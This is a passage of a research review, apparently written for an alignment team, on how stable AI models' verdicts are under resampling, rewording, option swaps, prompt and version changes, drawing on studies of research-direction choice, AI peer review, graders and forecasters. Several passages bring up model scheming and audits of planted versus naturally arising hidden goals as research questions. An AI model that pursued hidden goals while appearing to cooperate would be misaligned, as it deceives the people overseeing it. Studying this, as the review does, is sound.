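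The controls for short conversations suggest some precautions. Each copy could record its verdict before it opens the others' notes, and the notes could keep results separate from recommendations. The team could also occasionally give only the results to several fresh copies and compare their verdicts with that of the system that has been working all week.

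## Studies of verdicts on research itself

A few studies have asked AI systems to make research decisions, usually which direction a project should take next or whether a conference should accept a paper. Their samples are small, but applying their results to the alignment team's question takes much less guesswork than applying the results of an opinion survey.

### Choosing the next research direction

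Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models which of two directions a project should pursue next, given its goal and results so far. This is much like the team's question. They kept 19 of 41 machine-learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, hypotheses, main results and recommended future work. The researchers then paired these recommendations with alternatives of similar length from the future-work sections of similar papers, using only alternatives that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged distinct and plausible.

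This produced 80 pairs. One pair concerned a project that had trained search agents to answer questions from biomedical papers. The authors wanted to give the agents tools for things scientists do, such as following citations. The rival direction was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Each model received every pair in both orders and gave one reply per order at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

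| Model | Authors' direction both times | Rival both times | Switched with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5 | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
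| Tossing a coin | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

All eight models switched much less often than the 50% expected from coin flips. Their exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 80 pairs. The 95% interval for the switching rate is 7% to 22% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The middle column counts stable disagreements with the authors. These are not necessarily mistakes, because the rival direction may be better, and Trehan and Chopra treat the authors' choice as a reference point rather than the right answer. Different models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. On average, two models both stably preferred the rival on 15.6% of pairs, compared with about 7% if their disagreements had been independent. This suggests that the models were responding to something in the options, though it could be a shared bias as easily as a shared insight. In *IdeaTaste*,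 Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) study whether models choose as human researchers do, which is a separate question from stability, by comparing models' proposals with what research communities later published.

In a pilot, ten people, most without a postgraduate degree, tried 23 of the pairs. They chose the authors' direction in 61% of the 95 cases where they made a choice. Across all 80 pairs, the models chose it in 55% to 76% of the replies where they made a choice. But each person saw each pair in only one order, so the pilot doesn't show how stable people's choices are.

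The main experiment never repeated a prompt, so it didn't measure sampling stability, and some of the switches may be due to chance rather than the order. An earlier pilot gives some evidence on sampling stability, because each model answered each of its 35 three-option questions three times. Trehan and Chopra report a "T=0 determinism" of between 45.7% and 91.4%. They don't define the term, but it probably means the share of questions on which all three replies matched.

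If so, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 75%, gave mixed replies to a quarter of the questions. When three replies split two to one, a random pair of them disagrees two thirds of the time, so repeating a prompt would have changed this model's choice in at least 17% of cases. Changing the order switched its choice on 12.5% of pairs, so chance could explain all of those switches. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives about 10%, well below its switching rate of 28.7%, so the order probably mattered. The comparison is rough, since three options may produce more near-ties than two.

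### Changing the prompt

Trehan and Chopra then changed the prompt in four ways for the 169 cases in which a model had chosen the rival both times. The table shows the results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the flip rate for single replies.

| Change to the prompt | Rival both times | Switched with the order | Authors' direction both times | Single replies that flipped |
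|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different task sentence | 80.5 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 11 |
| No assigned role | 73.4 | 21.3 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Predict the authors' choice | 72.6 | 20.4 | 7.0 | 17 |
| No research goal | 66.9 | 26.0 | 7.1 | 20 |

Only the first change is a pure test of wording stability. It replaced "Which research direction should this project pursue next?" with "Which option is the better next move for this project?" Taking away the role of AI research assistant tests conversational stability. The other two changes can justify a different verdict, because a project's goal is relevant to what it should do next, and predicting the authors' choice is a different task. (That row covers 157 cases, because Gemini 3 Pro was unavailable.)

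When asked to predict the authors' choice, Claude Opus 4.5 switched to the authors' direction in 3 of its 21 cases. One case concerned an AI assistant for scientists. Both prompts included the facts that the assistant sent 90% of requests to the right component and that its weakest component was right 75% of the time. The model first reasoned from the 90% figure that a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time, and recommended work on long tasks. When asked what the authors would do, it focused on the weakest component and chose their plan to improve the system that coordinates the components.

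The researchers didn't rerun the original prompt as a control, so it is unclear how much of the change these prompts caused. They also selected cases that had come out the same way twice. Some would have done so by luck, and such cases tend to look less stable when retested, whatever the prompt. The table omits the pairs on which a model had agreed with the authors or had switched, so it doesn't give a flip rate for all 80 pairs.

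### Reviewing the same paper twice

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. Each reviewer rated the same version of each paper twice on a six-level scale, and the language models ran at their default temperature. The two ratings differed for 5% of papers with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and for 6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it gave only a rating. In the other set-ups, some of which asked for a written review first, the ratings differed for 10% to 38% of papers. All the language models ran with little reasoning, so systems that reason for longer may behave differently.

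A changed rating doesn't always change the decision. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) counted how often it did. Guo had 20 models review 24 ICLR 2027 submissions on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 means acceptance, and reran several of the models. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, estimates how many verdicts would have changed if each run had accepted the same number of papers but picked them at random.

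| Model | Accepted in the first run | Verdicts that changed | Changes expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 of 22 | 1 | about 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 24 | 1 | about 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 of 24 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 of 24 | 3 | 2.8 |

The two Claude models repeated their verdicts much more often than chance would predict. Gemini 4 Hydrogen gave the same verdict in both runs on 21 of 24 papers, but on the second run it rejected both papers it had accepted and accepted one it had rejected. This agreement was no better than chance, although two accepted papers are far too few to judge a model by. Two GPT models repeated all 24 of their ratings, but they had given nearly every paper a 2, so high agreement was almost guaranteed.

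In another part of his experiment, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from finished reviews, then had models rate the remaining text twice. The two Gemini models' results differed in 5 of 96 cases, compared with 8 of 48 when they reviewed the papers afresh. Some of the stripped reviews may have been too negative to leave much doubt about the rating. Even so, these models seem to vary more in which strengths and weaknesses they write down than in how they turn a given list into a rating. The alignment team could check this by having its system rate one written comparison of the two experiments several times.

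Verdicts that depend on many smaller judgments can be especially unstable. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, a submission passes only if it passes every relevant item on a checklist. Suppose there are 20 items and a submission independently passes each one in 99% of gradings. It passes overall in only 82% of gradings, and two gradings disagree on the overall verdict 30% of the time.

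*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) collected only one review per paper from each model, so it can't detect any of this variation. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) is more informative because it scored each paper five times and published the highest, lowest and mean scores.

### Changes outside the paper

Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts were stable under resampling but changed with its instructions, as GPT-4.1's did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. Guo accessed the model through Claude Code, a program that adds its own system prompt. When he replaced that prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", the share of papers the model accepted fell from 82% to 57%, so at least about a quarter of its verdicts must have changed. Two colleagues who use the same model through different programs could therefore get different advice. Claude Opus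 5.5 kept all 24 of its ratings.

Leysen and colleagues changed one section of the paper, the statement disclosing how its authors used AI. Statements about help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, lowered the ratings from Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence in the paper was the same, though a reviewer could have some reason to trust such experiments less.

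To see how this would affect decisions, they simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers with the highest ratings. They switched one accepted paper at a time to the new statement and measured how often it was then rejected. As a control, which Trehan and Chopra's retest lacked, they also measured how often a second review under the original statement led to rejection. Gemini 4 Argon, when giving only a rating, rejected 16 percentage points more of its accepted papers under the new statement than in the control.

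The effect also depended on how fine the reviewer's ratings were. Jev gives a probability for each rating. The statement removed an extra 13 percentage points of accepted papers when the researchers used Jev's most likely rating, and an extra 77 when they used its average rating, which can fall between levels. The average dropped by only 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. If the alignment team ranks ten proposals by scores with two decimals and funds the top three, trivial changes in the prompt may change which proposals get funded.

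Replacing the model with a newer version had the largest effect. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. The newer model rejected 95 papers that the older one had accepted and accepted none that the older one had rejected. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions get in did not close the gap. The two are different systems with similar names, so the change doesn't show that either lacked a view, but a team that uses the product all year would see it reject most of the work it used to accept.

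The models' rankings changed less than their verdicts. On 57 papers, the older version's acceptance rate was 44 percentage points higher than the newer one's, but the percentiles they assigned correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. When Guo had each version accept its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 when he used their ratings directly. Asking a changing system whether A is better than B may therefore be safer than asking whether A is worth funding, as long as the team asks for the comparison in both orders.

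### How often people disagree

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the conference's two programme chairs split the reviewers at random into two groups and had both review about a tenth of the papers, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees didn't know that another committee was reviewing the same paper.

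| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Conflicts expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The other committee would thus have rejected half of the accepted papers. Some of the conflicts involved papers that a committee had marked as borderline, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But two committees that were each unanimous reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, so unanimity within one committee did not guarantee the same decision from another.

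Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed conflicts with those expected by chance, is about 0.31 for 2014 and 0.35 for 2021. In Guo's experiment, kappa between the two runs is about 0.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 0.8 for the Claude models.

These figures don't show that the Claude models are steadier than a human reviewer, because the two committees consisted of different people, while the two runs used the same model. Neither experiment asked the same reviewers again after they had forgotten the paper, which would be the human equivalent of resampling. *APRES* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating and revising papers, makes this uneven comparison when it concludes that AI reviewers can be more consistent than committees. It also derived each decision from many comparisons between pairs of papers, which averages out much of the noise in any one reply.

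The fairer comparison is between disagreement among people and disagreement among different models, and it makes the models look much less steady. In *APRES*, some pairs of models from different families agreed less than random decisions would have. Leysen and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66 for pairs of their AI reviewers. For people, Guo calculated a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others, over 36,464 submissions. The human figure is probably lowered by the four-point rating scale, which produces many ties.

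The nearest human figure for choices between two options comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer had scored two papers differently, another reviewer preferred the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers in a given position usually changed from paper to paper, which makes the figure lower than it would be if the same two people had judged both papers. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. Even people who know the work well therefore often disagree about its merits.

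### A design for contested alignment questions

None of these studies covered contested questions in alignment research, such as how likely AI systems are to scheme (to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) or which research agenda a funder should support. Results from peer review may not carry over to these questions, because a reviewer can find most of the relevant evidence in the paper, while a forecast about scheming depends on assumptions not stated in the question. The experiments so far suggest how to test stability on such questions.

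Forty questions would be enough for a first study. In ten, the system would estimate a probability, for example that a developer will report before 2030 that a deployed model pursued a hidden goal for at least a week. Each event would need to be defined precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether it had happened. In another twenty, the system would choose which of two research agendas deserves a grant, given a description of about 150 words for each. In the last ten, it would choose which of two experiments to run next. Five of these thirty choices should be easy, with an obvious flaw in one option, because difficulty alone would not explain a system changing its answer on them.

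Each question needs five wordings. Three researchers who didn't write them would flag any wording that a sensible person could answer differently from the others, and the team would replace it. The choices would appear in both orders, and the system would answer with the name of the option instead of a letter. For probabilities, the team would instead ask both how likely the event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, so this also tests coherence.

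The team would run each wording in both forms ten times, for a total of 100 replies per question. It would use the default temperature and leave extended reasoning on, since that is how people consult these systems. It would turn web search off so that no new evidence enters between runs, and record the exact model version and system prompt. Ten repeats of each prompt are enough to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of wording, at least on average across the questions.

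*Contexts.* In four further conditions, the question would come after an instruction to act as a sceptical reviewer, a remark that the user prefers one of the options, 2,000 words of irrelevant text, or a new result that bears on the answer. Only the new result should change the verdict. Two replies per wording and form give 20 replies per question in each condition. For a single choice, the difference in rate from the original 100 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the rate is near 0.7. Averaged over all 30 choices, the standard error falls to about 2 points, so the study could detect a modest general tendency to follow the user but could not establish whether the system had done so on one question.

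The whole design needs 7,200 replies per model. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review. At that price the replies would cost about $420, and perhaps several times as much with long reasoning.

Forty alignment researchers would each answer 20 of the questions twice, eight weeks apart, which would yield 800 repeated answers. Half of the questions would be reworded for the second round. Afterward, the researchers would see their earlier answers and say whether a new result or argument had changed their minds, so that the team could count those changes separately. Some researchers would remember their first answers, which would make people look more stable than they are.

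Moore and colleagues' study compared single human answers with model probabilities. To avoid that mismatch, the team would draw random pairs of the model's replies and compare how often they differ with how often a researcher's two answers differ. It would also compare disagreement between researchers with disagreement between different models.

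## Whether stable answers are more often right

The alignment team has less reason to measure stability if a system's stable answers are right no more often than its unstable ones. Testing this requires questions with known answers, or human ratings that can substitute for them. Open research questions have neither, so the evidence comes mostly from AI graders, and also from knowledge tests, forecasts and chess.

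### Why agreement can be a sign of accuracy

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with two options each. It knows 60 of the answers and always gives them. On 20 questions it has no idea and splits evenly, and on the remaining 20 it has a mistaken belief and always gives the wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 70%. But it is right on 75% of the questions where its answer never changes (60 of 80), compared with 50% on the others. In general:

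accuracy of steady answers = share known ÷ (share known + share mistaken)

Repeating a question can therefore distinguish knowledge from guessing, but not from systematic error, because systematic error recurs in the same direction every time. If 20 of the model's stable answers came from knowledge and 60 from systematic error, only 25% of them would be right, and its unstable answers would be more likely to be correct.

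Majority voting relies on the idea that stable answers are more often right. In 2022, researchers at Google introduced a version called *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning about one problem and keeps the most common final answer. It suits problems with many possible answers. If a model solves an arithmetic problem correctly in 40% of chains and scatters the rest evenly over six wrong numbers, the right number usually wins the vote. When a model chooses between two experiments, all the wrong replies are the same, so voting helps only on questions where the model is right more than half of the time and lowers accuracy where it is usually wrong.

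In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested voting across repeated runs of AI graders. They ran three open-weight models three times each on the SummaC collection, asking whether each machine-written summary contradicted its source article. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of a model's accuracy on sound summaries and its accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50. The fourth column, which is not from the paper, estimates how accurate voting across three runs would be if each run's errors fell on summaries at random.

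| Model | One run | Majority of three runs | Majority if errors were independent | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 78.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 79.2 |

Voting helped all three models, but only by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Qwen3 would have gained almost 10 points if its errors had been independent, so most of its mistakes must have recurred on the same summaries. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling makes graders less accurate, but their evidence for this is weak because the losses were no larger than the usual spread between single runs.

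Votes are hard to count when answers are free text, because two replies can have the same meaning in different words. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues presented *semantic entropy*, which addresses this by grouping sampled replies by meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. Suppose the alignment team asks ten times for the main weakness of Experiment B. If six replies give the small sample, three the lack of a control and one the cost, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten give the small sample, even in different words, the entropy is 0.

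*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites this work and an earlier study by Manakul and colleagues as showing that inconsistency can indicate hallucination (fluent but invented content). The idea is that a model whose replies vary has little confidence in any of them. High entropy is therefore a reason to doubt an answer, but low entropy is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0.

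Rewording a question can expose some right answers that don't reflect knowledge. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each. The models ranked in much the same order on the paraphrases, but their accuracy fell significantly, whereas Faghih and colleagues had found that accuracy stayed about the same because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had seen the published wording in training and got some answers right from memory of the text. An answer that stays the same across paraphrases is better evidence of knowledge than one right answer to a well-known question, although neither study directly compares the accuracy of stable and unstable answers.

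### Coherence checks without an answer key

Coherence checks can find errors that a system repeats every time because they compare answers to different questions, while resampling and rewording compare answers that should be identical.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for systems whose answers people can't grade. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the football World Cup, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster breaks this rule, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Both forecasts could still be badly wrong even if they follow the rule.

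The researchers used chess to test the method on a system that plays much better than people. They ran the engine Leela Chess Zero in a deterministic mode, so it always gave the same position the same evaluation, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate dropped to 0% after that move.

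When Leela searched eight times as many positions, these failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, so coherence and playing strength improve together in this engine. But even an engine that beats every human fails some checks, so a failure proves that one answer is wrong, not that the adviser is worse than the alternatives. Fluri and colleagues are stricter and call such flaws a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions. The failure rate seems more useful than the mere existence of failures, if the checks are hard enough. A program that evolved positions to maximise the discrepancy found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

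The same method exposed simpler failures in language models from 2023. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. A non-expert can spot both errors without knowing the right forecast or the right bail decision.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherent forecasters are also more accurate. One of the simplest checks is whether a forecaster's probabilities satisfy P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The paper measures violations by how much a trader could earn from them. In its example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model two contracts at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats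 win and the other if the Republicans win. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. They report that their coherence measures, which are available immediately, correlate with Brier scores, which are available only once the events have been decided. The correlation is across forecasters, so it can help someone choose which system to ask, but not which of one system's forecasts to believe.

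Some of the connection is a matter of arithmetic, but not much. A forecaster that gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite has in effect given the event two probabilities, p and 1 − q. Replacing both with their average lowers the mean Brier score by a fixed amount, whatever happens:

guaranteed loss from incoherence = ((p + q − 1) ÷ 2)²

If p and q are both 0.6, this loss is only 0.01. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the check perfectly but scores 0.25, and one that coherently gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81. Incoherence on this check therefore worsens the score only slightly by itself. If coherence predicts accuracy well, the main reason is probably that forecasters who reason carefully do better on both.

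### A test on conceptual questions

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld ran a small experiment on questions closer to the alignment team's. He wants to know whether consistency can measure competence in philosophy and other conceptual subjects, where people rarely agree on the right answer but readily agree that two versions of a question should get the same answer. He used the LMCA dataset, in which models score critiques on conceptual topics. He had models reword critiques slightly, approved 398 of the rewrites by hand, and had each model score both versions of each critique 20 to 40 times.

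For each pair of versions, he estimated the squared difference between the two average scores and removed the part due to sampling:

squared difference between versions = (difference between average scores)² − (sum of the two variances) ÷ number of samples

The correction matters because chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.004 when scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each version gets 20 scores, even if the wording has no effect. He then divided the result by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset. Without this step, a model could look consistent just by giving every critique nearly the same score.

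Oesterheld measured competence by how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order. Across 32 models, inconsistency and error correlated at 0.38, excluding a Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, which he takes as evidence that the relation can't be very strong.

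A comment published with the post objects that consistency clearly rises with general capability, which probably confounds many of the results. More capable models may be both more consistent and better at judging critiques, without their consistency adding any information beyond their capability. Consistency could still help someone choose between unfamiliar systems because it would indicate capability, but a test with an answer key would probably indicate it better.

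A second experiment partly answers the objection because it used only one model. Oesterheld tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of instructions, examples and temperature, and found a correlation of 0.24 between inconsistency and error. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error between set-ups. Both measurements were very noisy, which usually weakens a correlation, so the true relation may be stronger. A similar experiment with an older model, Claude Haiku 3, found a correlation of only 0.03, but he couldn't complete it because the model had been retired.

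If two prompts for the same system seem equally good, the experiment gives the alignment team a slight reason to prefer the one whose scores change less under rewording. It doesn't show that the critiques a model scores most consistently are also the ones it scores most accurately, and the team would need to know that before trusting a single steady recommendation.

### Graders that agree with themselves and not with the answer key

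Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI graders on several sets of answers. One set, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively better, mostly because it is correct. For 17 of the graders, they repeated each comparison three to five times and also swapped the order of the two answers. All the graders ran at temperature 0, and nearly all had extended reasoning switched off or limited. The table shows six of them, with Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between repeats and Cohen's kappa for agreement with the answer key. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

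| Grader | Agreement between repeats | Verdicts that changed after the swap | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent grader across repeated samples, but it was among the least accurate. GLM-5 was the least consistent, yet it agreed with the answer key about twice as well as Qwen 3 8B did. Testing only for sampling stability would not have distinguished Qwen 3 8B from Claude Opus 4.6, but swapping the answers clearly does.

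The same pattern holds across all 17 graders. The next table gives correlations calculated from the paper's results for JudgeBench and for MT-Bench, where people said which of two chatbot replies they preferred.

| Measure of stability | Correlation with accuracy on JudgeBench | Correlation with agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that changed after the swap | −0.89 | −0.74 |
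| Agreement between repeats | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Leaving out Qwen 3 8B raises the figure from 0.32 to 0.60, so sampling stability may be slightly more informative than the table suggests. These are comparisons between models, so Oesterheld's problem with general capability applies here too.

Part of the strong result for swapping is arithmetic. If a verdict changes with the order of the options and one option really is better, the grader was wrong in at least one of the two orders. Qwen 3 8B changed 36.7% of its verdicts, so it must have gotten at least 18% wrong. It got about 35% wrong, so roughly 17 points of its errors were in verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. Setting ties aside, about 73% of its order-stable verdicts were right, compared with half of those that changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 97% of order-stable verdicts were right, so order stability is a much more reliable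 sign of a correct verdict from Opus than from Qwen.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found far lower self-agreement. On MT-Bench, the alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for the DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, while Norman and colleagues report 0.992 on the same benchmark for the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The difference is probably mainly because Haldar and Hockenmaier left sampling on. Earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite found that repeats matched in over 95% of cases at temperature 0 but in as few as 70% at temperature 1.

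Self-agreement may be more informative with sampling on. The three models Haldar and Hockenmaier tested ranked in the same order for self-agreement and for accuracy, on both SummaC and MT-Bench. Three models of different ability are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because sampling exposes guesses that temperature 0 would repeat.

### Precise scores that are wrong

Some errors remain even when sampling is on. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Most of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a finding.

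On the Brazilian essays, nine of the 12 models needed only one run to reach the study's standard for a repeatable score, and the other three needed two. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every model's scores had a correlation with human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't reflect the largest difference between the graders, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves it unchanged.

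Two of the three least repeatable graders, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, were among the four with the smallest typical error, about 165 points. All three needed a second run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only one and had the largest error, 243 points. The errors are relative to human scores from websites that mark practice essays, so some of the difference may be the humans' error. Two trained people had scored every English essay, and on three of the four sets of those essays even the best model was less accurate than a second person.

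In the study, random differences between runs made up about a fifth of the variance that came from the graders rather than the essays. The rest came from some graders being harsher than others and from graders ranking the essays differently. Asking the same model a thousand times would remove only that fifth. Comparing a model with people on 100 essays and correcting for the average difference did more, lowering the typical error from 191 points to 160 on essays not used for the correction. Removing a shared error therefore requires information from outside the model.

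*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the same contrast on a smaller scale. Two small models each scored 300 replies three times, with scores out of 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their scores can't explain the low correlations. Llama 3 8B, the steadier model, was off by 27.7 points on average, and Qwen2.5 7B by 18.6. Most of Llama 3 8B's error ran in one direction, since it scored replies 23 points too high on average. These results show that a model can easily repeat the same wrong score, though both models are small and old, and better ones might do much better.

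### What a majority vote recovers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how many runs it takes to find a model's usual verdict. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of replies to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair, and the majority of the 50 runs served as the reference verdict. A single run matched the reference 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed three runs to match it with 90% probability and 11 runs to reach 95%. For the 15 tasks where the verdicts varied most, it needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

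These numbers measure how quickly a vote settles on the model's usual verdict. The study has no answer key, so it can't show how often that verdict is right, although Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect". If a model picks the worse option in 70% of replies, a majority vote of 11 replies will pick it 92% of the time, so adding votes would make the advice steadier but worse.

In many of these comparisons, the two options may have been equally good. When the graders scored each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 10, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4. Graders who have to choose between nearly equal replies can still produce a clear majority, just as many models chose John over Bob in an imaginary election.

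The majority verdict also depended on the prompt and the grader. Yagubyan gave both graders a differently worded prompt for ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two graders' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks. The alignment team could therefore use eleven votes to find out fairly reliably what one model tends to recommend in response to one prompt, but on close questions another prompt or model could easily give a different majority.

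### When every reply shares an assumption

Among these measures, stability under a swap of the options is the most closely related to accuracy, though the evidence comes from comparisons of two answers to a task. It works there because many errors come from habits unrelated to the content, such as favouring the first option. Agreement between samples is a much better sign of accuracy when errors are mostly guesses, as with factual questions and short calculations, than when a model errs in one direction, as graders do with essays. Coherence correlates with accuracy among forecasters, and stability under rewording correlates weakly with accuracy among models that score critiques, but general capability may explain much of both correlations.

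Research questions are the hardest case for all these methods. Suppose the alignment team's system falsely assumes that a hidden goal planted by researchers behaves like one that develops in ordinary training. If that were true, auditors who learned to find planted goals would also find natural ones, which would be a strong argument for Experiment A. All ten replies will therefore recommend A, and so will a vote among a hundred replies. Semantic entropy will be 0 because every reply gives the same reason. The system will also pass coherence checks, for example by giving A an 80% chance of being the more informative experiment and B a 20% chance.

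Rewording the question and swapping the options won't reveal the error either. They change only things that shouldn't matter, and the assumption is part of what the question is about, so every fair paraphrase keeps it. In the earlier formula, this one belongs to the share of questions the model is mistaken about. That share is probably small for school-level facts. It could be much larger for questions that researchers have only started to study, because the model may have learned a popular but untested assumption from papers. Nobody has measured the share, and without it the formula can't be used to calculate how much evidence a steady verdict provides.

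Asking a different model is a better check, but still a limited one, because different models learn from much of the same text. Trehan and Chopra found that models tended to disagree with a paper's authors on the same pairs of research directions. Ten models that all learned the assumption from the same papers would agree on it whether or not it was true.

The reasons in the replies are more useful to the team than the number of votes. The team could list the premises that all the replies rely on and ask the system, in fresh conversations, what it would recommend if each premise were false. If the system switches from A to B when it assumes the claim about planted goals is false, its case for A depends on that claim. The team can then look for evidence about the claim, ask people who doubt it, or run a small test that compares planted goals with ones that emerged in training. Any of these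 would provide the kind of outside information that improved the essay graders and that more samples from the same system cannot provide.

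## Why some models are more stable, and what training for stability does

A model's stable view is better evidence of judgment if it comes from knowledge than if it comes from habit or from training that rewarded stability itself. Comparing models of different ages, sizes and training can help separate these causes, although developers usually change all three at once.

### One gamble, asked hundreds of times

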